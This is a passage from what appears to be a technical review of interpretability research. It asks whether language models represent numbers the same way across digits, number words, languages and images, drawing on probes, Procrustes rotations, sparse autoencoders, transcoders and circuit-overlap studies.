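$$M^2 = \min_{s,R,t}\ \lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y\rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I.$$

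Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every number, and the condition on $R$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The remaining error $M^2$ is the Procrustes disparity. Once both sets are centred, the best $R$ is $UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

A small disparity again shows only that some rotation aligns the notations, and according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a CKA close to 1 already guarantees that. To test whether they share directions, researchers can recompute the error with $R$ fixed to the identity. In the two-dimensional example, the error is zero with the rotation, but without it the best scale is zero and all of the variation remains unexplained.

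### Digits and English words from 1 to 9

Hu and colleagues wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three", and ran them through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematics. They recorded the activation at the number, usually three quarters of the way through the layers.

In BERT, the two notations occupied separate regions, with the numbers arranged in a similar order within each. The researchers take this as evidence that they share the same relations between numbers but don't fully converge on one representation. For Qwen2.5-Math, the researchers added sentences from Wikipedia and found that digits and words formed nearly parallel layouts. Odd and even numbers also separated along one axis in both notations. This axis was almost independent of the one for size, at 88.8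 degrees to it. The axis for prime and composite numbers was less independent of size, at 68.8 degrees.

These results are visual, and Hu and colleagues do not give a number for how well the words align with the digits. Their best-known figure, an average Procrustes disparity of about 0.010, compares tasks. Numbers in sentences about quantities, for instance, have nearly the same arrangement as numbers in sentences about order. With shuffled number labels, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. Their overlap scores, computed only on digits, measure how much of one task's variation lies along another task's main axes. Most were below 0.2, while canonical correlations between tasks were typically 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers did not run these comparisons between digits and words, so the figures do not show that "3" and "three" share a geometry in different axes.

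The plots could even support the opposite reading. The BERT picture comes from t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together. It doesn't reliably preserve the distance between clusters or their orientation, so separate regions in the plot could come from a constant offset as easily as from a rotation. The Qwen2.5-Math layouts come from principal component analysis, which is linear and keeps parallel lines parallel. If the digits and words follow parallel paths there, going from 1 to 9 moves the activation in roughly the same direction in both notations, which would suggest shared directions plus an offset. However, the two plotted dimensions contain only part of the variation, and the axes might differ in the rest.

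The shared odd-even axis has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues drew it between the average odd number and the average even number, apparently using digits and words together. If digits and words had separate odd-even axes, equally strong and at right angles to each other, the combined axis would lie at 45 degrees to both, and each notation would still show about 71% of its full separation along it. Computing the axis from digits alone and then applying it to words would avoid this. The wording of the sentences could also produce the separation. In one example, "The set of odd numbers includes three", Qwen2.5-Math has already processed "odd" by the time it reaches "three".

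Nine numbers are also too few to show much about a geometry. If the digits 1 to 9 were spaced evenly along one line and the words logarithmically along another, a rotation with one scale would still account for 91% of the variation, even though "eight" and "nine" would be much closer together than "one" and "two". Shuffling the labels destroys the order, so a better score than the shuffled one may show only that both notations put the numbers in order. Nine centred points also span at most eight dimensions, and the fitted rotation is arbitrary in all the others, so it may fail for ten if the word "ten" uses a dimension that the first nine did not.

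### A causal test with text and pictures

Juan and colleagues ran the closest causal test, though they compared text with images rather than different notations. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same digits in black on white. Gemma processes both in one residual stream, so we can ask whether text and images use the same directions there. The two inputs and two operations make four conditions, with 5,050 problems for each operation. They kept only the problems that the model solved correctly in both text and images.

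For each condition, the researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a causal subspace, a small set of axes that controls the answer. This method leaves the model unchanged and trains the axes by gradient descent. Each training step takes two problems with different answers, exchanges their coordinates along the current axes, and then adjusts the axes to make the other problem's answer more likely. They worked at layer 43 of 48, on the last token before the answer, and used 22 axes because 16 lost too much of the effect seen with 32. Exchanging these 22 coordinates made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the condition.

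They then used the axes learned from text to edit activations from images, and the reverse. Because some conditions are easier to control than others, they measured success relative to the destination's own axes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{success with borrowed axes} - \text{success with random axes}}{\text{success with own axes} - \text{success with random axes}}.$$

For the same operation, axes borrowed between text and images recovered 53.2% of the effect on average, ranging from 30.3% for text axes on image additions to 69.2% for image axes on text subtractions. Recovery was higher when the operation was switched within text or within images, averaging 77.3%.

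The researchers next tried to convert changes from one condition into the other. If an edit in text moves the 22 coordinates by $\Delta z_{\text{text}}$, they looked for a rotation $Q$ and a scale $\alpha$ such that

$$\Delta z_{\text{image}} \approx \alpha\,Q\,\Delta z_{\text{text}},$$

and tested the result on problems that they had not used for the fit.

| Change carried between text and images, same operation | Average recovery |
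|---|---|
| Borrowed axes, no conversion | 53.2% |
| Fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scale | 91.4% |
| Unrestricted linear map | 96.3% |
| Scale without rotation | 0.6% |
| Random rotation and fitted scale | 0.5% |

An unrestricted map adds only a small gain, so almost all of the usable match is a rotation and a change of size. The fitted scale from text to images was about 0.65, so the same numerical change is smaller in images. It took 16 to 19 of the 22 directions to reach 95% of the full effect.

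The scale-only edit could fail even if text and images used identical directions. Training can find the same 22-dimensional space twice but with different axes, because any rotation within the space controls the answer equally well. Coordinates from one run are therefore meaningless in another without a fitted rotation. The 53.2% figure is the evidence that text and images use different directions, though it also means that their directions overlap substantially.

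The rise from 53.2 to 91.4% also doesn't measure the benefit of rotation alone, because the borrowed axes weren't trained on the destination, while the rotated edits used axes that were. To separate the two effects, one could keep only the part of the unrotated text edit that lies along the image axes and measure its recovery.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar effect within ordinary digits. In Llama-3-8B, Yan learned directions that change one digit of a three-digit sum, for example from 423 to 453. The directions for the tens digit worked when the hundreds digit was the same as during training, but often failed when it differed. A Procrustes rotation between the two contexts largely restored their effect, while random rotations and rotations meant for another context did not. Yan fitted each rotation on the directions for all the digit values together,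 so the test doesn't show that it would work for a value left out. Still, the result shows that a rotation can be needed even when the notation and modality stay the same. By contrast, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, could copy the activations of individual neurons between equations, word problems and code without a rotation.

### Readout directions and hidden directions

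All four conditions lead to an answer in digits, so the similarity at layer 43 might come only from this shared output. To test this, Juan and colleagues split each set of 22 axes in two. The output layer distinguishes the ten digits along nine dimensions, so they rotated the axes within each causal subspace until nine axes, the readout directions, contained all of the subspace's connection to those dimensions. Moving along the other 13 doesn't directly make one digit more likely than another.

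The readout directions control the digit being written. When the researchers removed the output layer's nine dimensions from the causal subspace, exchanging the remaining dimensions produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. When they removed nine random dimensions instead, the exchange succeeded 33.9 to 79.1% of the time. Exchanging only the 13 hidden coordinates succeeded in changing the whole answer just 3.2 to 6.4% of the time.

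The directions hidden from the output layer still contain the number. The researchers fitted a rotation and scale on 80 of the 100 possible results, then used them to convert the other 20 from one condition to another. The nearest match among those 20 was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 13 random hidden directions and 5% for guessing. The 20 results were not used to fit the rotation and scale, but they were included in the training that found the axes.

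Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, a 5 and then a 2, so it could use the hidden directions to store the rest of the answer while it writes the 5. To check, the researchers built activations from two answers with the same first digit, for example by taking the readout coordinates from a problem whose answer is 52 and the hidden coordinates from one whose answer is 57. The model still wrote the 5, with a probability of 96.5%. Its most likely next digit was the one from the hidden coordinates, here the 7, in 77.6% of cases. When the hidden coordinates came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, the probability of this 7 was only 2%.

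The edit after layer 43 changes what the remaining layers store at that token, and attention heads read this when the model processes the next token. At layer 44 of the next step, the edit's effect was almost unrelated to the output directions for digits, but at layer 45 it pointed largely along them. The model itself therefore moves the information into the directions it uses to output digits.

Juan and colleagues conclude that the hidden directions hold an abstract number. The directions do hold more than the last digit. Twenty candidates have at most ten different last digits, so knowing only the last digit would identify the right number at most half the time, well below 75.5%. But the directions could still hold a plan for writing both digits, since every problem in the experiment ends with an answer in digits. The same arrangement appeared when the model only had to repeat a number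 such as 43, which is equally consistent with a plan and a concept of quantity. Removing the output directions for the current digit rules out only the simplest version of the shared-output explanation.

A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results for the hidden directions, although its 32 causal axes controlled the full answer in only 30 to 40% of cases. Exchanging the hidden coordinates raised the share of cases with the alternative second digit from 5.3% to 38.9%. The replication doesn't include the comparison between borrowed and rotated axes, so the 53.2% and 91.4% figures come from Gemma alone.

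### The same test for "7" and "seven"

The pictures contain the same Hindu-Arabic digits as the text, so the experiment varies modality, not notation. It shows that one network can represent numbers in the same arrangement along partly different axes, and that a rotation can map a causal edit from one set of axes to the other. It is still unknown whether this happens with "7" and "seven".

The method would need few changes. Researchers could give a model "17 + 35 =" and "seventeen + thirty-five =", ask for the answer in digits both times, and learn one set of causal axes for each notation. They would keep only the sums that the model solves in both notations, which would exclude many of the spelled-out sums in smaller models. They could then edit the spelled-out sums with the axes learned from digits, using activations from spelled-out sums only. Finally, they could repeat the edit with a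 rotation fitted on some of the numbers and tested on the rest.

Success without the rotation would point to shared directions, and success only with it would point to a shared geometry. If even an unrestricted linear map failed, there would be no good evidence of either. Recovery between notations needs a baseline, because digits in two different sentences may already use somewhat different axes. A recovery of 70% between notations would suggest that notation matters if two wordings with digits recover 95%, but not if they recover 72%, since the change in wording could then explain most of the loss.

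The last token of the operand "thirty-five" is a better place to edit than the last token before the answer, where an edit would leave the shared-output problem unsolved. Researchers could make the edit in a middle layer where digit and word expressions are most alike. Replacing 35 with 38 there should raise the sum by 3. Asking for some of the answers in words would also help, but the researchers would then have to remove the output directions for tokens such as "fifty" as well as those for digits.

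The published transfer results suggest that the digit axes would work at least partly for number words without being rotated. Levy and Geva's digit probes read most English number words up to "fifty" correctly, which would be very unlikely if the word axes were at right angles to the digit axes. The remaining errors are consistent with a partial rotation.

### Whether a shared arrangement counts as a common feature

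Hu and colleagues would count the same arrangement on different axes as shared, because a rotation preserves all the relations between numbers, and they define sharing by those relations. The results of Juan and colleagues support this view. They went from text additions to image subtractions by combining two rotations, one for the modality and one for the operation. Such combinations recovered 79.9% of the effect, against 80.7% for a rotation fitted directly. They also put all four conditions into common coordinates and, using only text additions, learned a transformation that takes each number to the next. It found the right successor in 65 to 70% of new cases in each condition. There would be little reason to expect this if the four codes were unrelated and only happened to look alike in pairs.

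The case against calling this a shared feature is that a neuron reading the digit axis in the two-dimensional example receives zero from every number word. It can't respond to "seven" unless an earlier part of the network has rotated the word's activation, and the rotation the researchers fitted isn't part of the network. An edit or a monitor built on the digit axis would miss the words too.

Two codes can also have the same geometry without being connected, because both describe numbers. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) plotted word vectors for "one" to "five" in English and "uno" to "cinco" in Spanish, and found similar arrangements that could be matched by rotating and scaling them. The vectors for each language were trained separately, so they had no common network in which to share a feature. Their arrangements were similar because the words are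 used in similar ways in both languages.

"The same arrangement in different axes" is an accurate and informative description if one rotation converts every number word into its digit, but it is much less informative if the rotation changes with the size of the number and the type of sentence. For ordinary words, *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best linear map between two languages changed from one neighbourhood of words to another. Yan's digit directions needed a separate rotation for each context even within one notation.

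The objection about the missing rotation would no longer apply if the network performed the rotation itself. An attention head multiplies its input by a matrix before writing the result to another position, and that matrix can map one set of axes onto another. A head might therefore convert number words from their own axes to those of the digits, after which the two notations would share a feature in the full sense. Finding such a head would require patching its output on word prompts and checking whether the digit probe stops decoding "seven" as 7.

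## What sparse autoencoders find: number features that cross notations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike a probe, learns without labels, so a feature active on "7", "seven" and "siete" would reflect a grouping in the model's own activations.

### Training an autoencoder

An SAE converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f(h)$, most of them zero, and uses these to rebuild it as $\hat h$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

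$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(h)\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, so the loss is lower when a few features are enough to rebuild the activation. In their own SAEs, He and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features and set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. The SAEs that Qian and Scherrer use have 10,000 to 100,000 features, of which only hundreds are active at once.

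### Comparing the features active on two notations

To test whether notations share features, researchers could place "7", "seven" and "siete" in matching sentences and record which features are active on each at every layer. If $A$ and $B$ are two such sets, their overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap needs a baseline, because many features have nothing to do with the number. Suppose 50 features are active on each number, of which 10 represent its value, 15 its notation, and 25 other things such as its position in the sentence. Suppose also that digits and words share all 10 value features.

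| Pair | Features in both | Features in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" and "seven" | 35 | 65 | 0.54 |
| "7" and "5" | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| "7" and "five" | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |

Here "7" has more in common with "5" than with "seven", although the two notations share every value feature. Using "5" as the baseline therefore tests whether value matters more than notation. To find out whether the notations share any value features, the right baseline is "five". It also helps to check that the shared features themselves are inactive on other numbers.

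Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that translations share more features as the text gets longer. In matching English and French paragraphs, the last sentences tended to share more features than the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend, so the increase probably isn't just noise from features that are active everywhere. These results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, suggest that comparing isolated tokens such as "7" and "siete" could underestimate how much the model shares between them.

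An active feature may have no effect on the answer. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, therefore ranked features by their influence. For each of up to 23 languages, they trained a probe on a grammatical property, used attribution patching to find the 32 features that affected the probe most, and computed the overlap between languages. Then they switched off the features shared by at least two languages and measured how much worse the probes became. The properties included singular and plural, gender and tense, so the results are not evidence about numerals, but the method would transfer easily. For numbers, one could rank features by their effect on the model's own answer to "7 + 2", then switch off the top ones in "seven plus two" and "siete más dos".

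No one seems to have published this test for numbers. The available evidence comes from one study of ordered sequences, a set of case studies by Anthropic, and individual entries in public feature dictionaries.

### Successor heads and the last digit

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, provided the first such evidence while studying how models continue a sequence. They followed one short path through the network, on which a token $t$ produces the output scores

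$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t).$$

The token's stored vector $W_E\,t$ goes through the first layer's MLP, then the matrix $W_{OV}$ of a single attention head, then the output layer $W_U$. The researchers ran this on eight series: the numbers 1 to 200, the words "one" to "twenty" and "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviations of both, and the letters of the alphabet. They called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, the next item scored higher than any other item in the same series.

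They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large. Most of their experiments concern a head in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. They collected 64 prompts from ordinary text that required the next number or letter in a list, and in all 64 this head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. The examples they show include digits, letters and a Roman numeral ("ii" after "i").

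To see what the head responds to, Gould and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features on the output of the first MLP. They used mostly the digit strings 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, plus tokens from the other series, because a balanced set would have been too small. Given this imbalance, they interpreted only the features for digit strings, then used the output scores to test whether these features also worked for words.

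For each number from 0 to 99, the researchers looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often had the same most important feature. On average, the most common one was shared by 58.5% of the ten numbers with a given last digit. The researchers averaged these features over 100 training runs to get ten directions, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. When they passed $f_i$ through the successor head, numbers ending in $i + 1$ scored highest. They saw the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium.

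According to Gould and colleagues, the modulo-10 feature $f_2$ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "twelve", "second" and "February". They checked the SAE's result with a linear probe trained only on digit strings to predict the last digit. The probe's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the SAE features. The probe classified 94 of 102 tokens from other series, including Roman numerals, correctly. The eight errors were January, December, three days of the week and three Roman numerals, so it classified every number word correctly, from "one" to "nineteen".

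This is a second case of transfer from digits to English words, in a much earlier layer than Levy and Geva's. It covers only the last digit and single-token words. Still, the probe classified "twelve" as 2, which is hard to explain by spelling because the word doesn't contain "two". Probes for other remainders did less well. Even for days of the week, where a period of 7 would be natural, the modulo-10 probe got four of seven right and the modulo-7 probe got none.

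Gould and colleagues then edited the vectors. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", they computed

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{"fifth"}) - k f_5 + k f_7,$$

where $k$ depends on how strongly $f_5$ is present. The successor head then gave its highest score to "eighth". When the new last digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The published tables show a similar rate for "ten" to "nineteen". There were more failures for "zero" to "nine", mostly where the edit had to move a small number a long way.

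Edits meant to produce a smaller digit usually failed. Trying to change 35 to 33, for example, produced high scores for 43. The researchers attribute this to the head's general preference for larger numbers, which the ten features don't capture. Edits on days and letters didn't work in either direction.

Features learned mostly from digits could change number words without any rotation, so the two notations appear to share directions for the last digit near the start of the network. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that "5" and "five" are already close before the first layer. But nobody checked whether the edits changed the full model's next word, only how they affected the output of one head. The features also worked for many month names, so they may encode position in a series more than quantity.

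Other experiments in the study support a common code for position. The map that recovered Roman numerals splits each token's vector into a part for position and a part for the series. The researchers combined the position part from one series with the series part from another. All 500 new test pairs gave the right token, and 90% were still right after the successor head. In informal tests, the researchers also applied the map to words outside any series, and it gave 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week".

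The 12.5% result after the successor head understates how well these heads handle Roman numerals, because it comes from vectors that the map had assembled. When Gould and colleagues used the numerals' own vectors, the successor heads scored highly in all the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, although Roman numerals were not among the series that defined these heads.

### Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

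In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features rather than an SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder replaces the model's MLPs and approximates their outputs using a few active features. A mechanism found in the replacement is only a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention confirms it. The researchers say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from those successes.

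To find out what each feature does when the model adds, researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the approximate size of the answer while others compute its last digit. One last-digit feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

The same feature was active in many texts that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rose by a constant amount from row to row, and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both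 end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The citation is the most informative example for notation because the text never states 1959, one of the numbers to add. The model has to recall when the journal began, so the feature can use a number the model supplies itself as well as one it reads. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at the expression (4 + 5) * 3, where features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Because these features do more than prepare the next token, a shared output does not fully explain their reuse.

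However, every written number in these examples is in digits. The study shows that addition features work across different kinds of text, but doesn't report whether the feature for 6 and 9 is active on "thirty-six plus fifty-nine". Anyone with access to the transcoder could check this by repeating the 10,000 sums in words.

Open models have similar features, but some of these features may just be single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined three public transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, a model in which earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Most of the transcoder features that write to the same output directions match one of these neurons, and only the matching features had a strong effect. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy on additions from 94.3% to 30.6%. The paper describes a second, weaker group of features as an artefact of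 training the transcoder. A feature that responds faintly to both "7" and "seven" could also be an artefact, so researchers would need to test its effect before counting it as shared.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues' evidence on different languages is about ordinary words. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagram for each prompt.

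Interventions confirmed that the shared features affect the model's output. The researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym in the right language each time. The swap took effect only at about four times the normal strength. Replacing the features for "small" with English features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Edits learned in one language thus work in another without rotation. If number features behave the same way, those from "seven" should be able to replace those for "cinco" in a Spanish sum.

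They also measured feature overlap on translated paragraphs and compared it with the overlap between unrelated ones. Features near the beginning and end of the network were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more widely shared. Overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages. The paragraphs covered many topics, and the researchers report no separate result for numbers.

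Language-specific features follow a related pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were each specific to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features common to at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. The search kept only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens in some language. A feature for the number seven is active on far fewer tokens, so the search would exclude it even if all 15 languages shared it.

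### Features for seven in public dictionaries

The clearest candidate for a shared number feature in public dictionaries is a Neuronpedia entry from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One model labeled it as detecting the number seven, either as "7" or as the Portuguese word "sete", while another labeled it only "numbers". If the first label is right, this feature crosses both notation and language about a third of the way through the network.

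In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists a feature for the number or concept of seven, active on about one token in a thousand. The tokens it promotes most are typical continuations of "7" or "seven", such as "th", "zip" (as in the program 7-Zip), "deadly" (as in the seven deadly sins), "-figure", and a Japanese ending used in counting things. Some of these usually follow the digit and others the word, which would make sense if the feature were active on both.

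A label can also be narrower than the feature's apparent effect. Neuronpedia labels a feature from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B-IT as the word "seven", but the feature promotes the token "7" most, and the Dutch "zeven" is also near the top. The entry lists no texts on which the feature is active, so readers can't check the label there.

The examples from very early layers appear more specific. Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B as the word "Seven". It gives two labels to a feature in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, one for the number seven in general and one for "seven" before a noun or adjective. The five entries come from four model families and sizes and were found by searching for the word "seven", so they don't establish that features become less tied to notation in later layers. No systematic study seems to have counted such features or recorded the layers in which they occur.

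### Why one value may have several features

An SAE may learn separate features for "7" and "seven" even if the two share a direction. Suppose the vector for "7" is the sum of a digit direction and a seven direction, and the vector for "seven" is the sum of a word direction and the same seven direction. The three directions are orthogonal and have length 1. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction, so that each input activates two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn one feature for the whole vector of "7" and another for that of "seven", so that each input activates a single feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

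A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use separate features for a number's value and its notation, or one feature for each combination of the two. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. This is also true when the SAE counts active features, since the second solution activates one feature and the first activates two. However, the second solution needs a larger dictionary. For ten numbers in three notations, it takes 30 features, while the first takes 13.

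Researchers call this feature splitting. The split features would still be related in direction. In the example, the features for "7" and "seven" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while those for "7" and "five" are at right angles. Someone who compares only which features are active would miss this similarity and conclude that there is no shared value feature.

Splitting by spelling does occur. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found several features for the same initial letter in a model's last layer, some promoting short tokens that begin with "b" and others longer ones that begin with "br". Its explanation is feature splitting, possibly driven by how often the letter combinations occur. He and colleagues mention a related problem, feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the activity of a broader one. For example, a general feature for seven might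 be active on "seven" and "siete" but inactive on "7", because a feature for the digit had replaced it there. They suggest that splitting and absorption may explain why one of their larger dictionaries was less reliable, though they don't test this.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no clear mathematical criterion for whether an SAE's features are the units the language model itself uses.

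Labels are another source of error. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each feature with the five different tokens that activated it most strongly in a large set of mathematical texts. If variants of "7" took all five places, the label wouldn't show a weaker but consistent response to "seven" or "siete". Labels written by language models have similar gaps. Andrylie and colleagues tested theirs by having a model predict, from the label, whether a feature would be active on new text. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions that a feature would be active were right 85% of the time, but they caught only 64% of the cases where it was. Those labels were for language-specific features, but if number labels are similar, a feature labelled "the digit 7" could easily respond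 to other notations.

The text used to train the SAE also limits which features it can find. Gemma Scope, the source of many Gemma features on Neuronpedia, was trained mainly on English. An SAE that has rarely processed "siete" is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and may also reconstruct the activation badly, leaving the number's value in the reconstruction error instead of in any feature. The problem is probably worse for rarer digits such as "७". Brinkmann and colleagues also trained their SAEs on mostly English text, but they first confirmed that the SAEs could reconstruct activations from other languages. A missing shared feature could count as evidence against sharing only after the same check had been done for each notation of the number.

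## Whether the same heads and neurons do the work

Attention heads and MLP neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas an SAE's features depend partly on how researchers trained the SAE. Comparing heads and neurons therefore avoids problems such as feature splitting. Researchers find the heads and neurons that matter most when a model works in digits, do the same for words, and compare the two sets. They can also remove the shared parts, or keep only those, and check how the answers change.

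A shared neuron is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a shared head. A neuron reads one fixed direction, so it can respond to both "7" and "seven" only if their activations have a similar component along that direction. A head moves information along many directions at once, so it could carry digits and words to the last token along different ones.

### Counting in digits, words and months

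One of the earliest comparisons used counting instead of arithmetic. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, continues rising sequences of digits, number words and months. They placed the sequences in short texts such as "Jeremy born in 4. Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in" and changed only the sequence members between versions.

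The corrupted prompts kept the notation but broke the order, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". A head that only detects digits behaves similarly on both prompts, so the comparison picks out heads that respond to the order. The metric was the logit difference, which is the model's output score for the correct next member minus its score for the last member in the prompt. After "1 2 3", this is the score for 4 minus the score for 3.

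Lan and colleagues started with the whole network and replaced the activation of one head or MLP at a time with its average on corrupted prompts. They kept each replacement unless it brought the logit difference below 80% of its original value. The resulting digit circuit has 14 heads and the number-word circuit has 19, with 13 in common. Their Jaccard overlap, the measure used above for SAE features, is 13/20, or 0.65. Two random sets of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.06. The month circuit has 13 heads and an overlap of 0.42 with the digit circuit.

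The table shows how much the logit difference falls when one of the most important heads is missing from the circuit. In a label such as 4.4, the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

| Head | Apparent role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Recognises repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Finds tokens of the same kind | 28% | 19% | Not in circuit |
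| 4.4 | Finds neighbouring members in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Brings sequence information to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Promotes the next member (a successor head) | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The number-word circuit contains every head in the digit circuit except 5.0, plus six others, two of which also help with months. When Lan and colleagues kept only the digit circuit, GPT-2 Small retained 81% of the logit difference on digits but 48% on number words. With only the number-word circuit, it retained 81% on number words and 87% on digits. The model therefore seems to continue number words with the digit heads plus some others. These extra heads might convert between notations, but the researchers did not test what they do.

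Two notations can also depend on the same head to very different degrees. Removing head 0.1 from the complete model lowered the logit difference by 5% for digits and 92% for number words. The researchers suggest that, for digits, other parts of the model take over when a head is missing.

MLP 9 is probably the main component that finds the next member of a sequence. For almost all digit prompts, the logit lens showed the sequence's last member just before MLP 9 and the next member just after it. Number words were less regular. Given "six seven eight nine", the model's top prediction was "10" after MLP 9 and became "ten" only after MLP 11, the last MLP. In such cases, the model seems to compute the value before the notation, with digits as the intermediate form. The clearest examples all have "ten" as the answer, so this may not be a general mechanism.

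In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found three attention heads that matter for digits, number words and months. Removing the most important one, head 20.17, lowered the logit difference by 57%, 40% and 27% respectively. They then set the 80 to 90 heads in each full circuit to zero and tested the model on 50 two-digit additions. The model failed every addition without the number-word heads, compared with about a third without 100 random heads. It also failed every addition without the month heads, so these heads apparently do something general. Their importance for both digits and words is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes value in the same way in both.

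The Spanish result rests on two prompts, because Llama-2-7B could not reliably count in Spanish. After "dos tres cuatro cinco", for example, it wrote the digit "6" instead of "seis". It did continue "uno dos tres", but removing either head 20.17 or head 16.0 alone stopped it. For "seis siete ocho", the researchers had to remove the larger sets. De Varda and colleagues cite this work as finding a shared circuit for digits and Spanish number words, but two prompts are weak evidence for that claim.

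### From counting to arithmetic

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It found that attention carries information about the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs around layer 20 add information about the result.

One experiment separated information about the operands from information about the result by patching activations between problems with different answers, then between problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers had similar effects in both cases. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply when the answer was the same, so these MLPs carry information about the result.

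Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most important neurons for problems in digits and in number words, and found that half were the same. The overlap with a task that only required retrieving a number from the prompt was 22 to 23%, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. Later studies have mostly examined the same location, the MLP neurons at the last token, which may represent the answer more than the numbers in the question.

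### Sums in digits and in three languages

De Varda and colleagues ran the largest comparison between notations. They tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions. The problems are split evenly between two and three terms, with operands of two or three digits, and half require carrying. Each problem appears in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words in English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian.

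To find the units that matter, the researchers paired each problem with a copy in which plus and minus signs are swapped, such as 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both versions, whether right or wrong, and measured how strongly it preferred the first answer to the second. On a scale where this preference, $M$, is 0 for the swapped problem and 1 for the original, attribution patching gives unit $i$ the score

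$$\big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(x')$ are the unit's activations on the original and swapped problems. They scored every MLP unit at the last token of the prompt and averaged the scores over all problems. The top 1% of units in each notation form its circuit.

A Jaccard overlap $J$ between two sets of equal size is easier to interpret as the share $s$ of each set that also belongs to the other:

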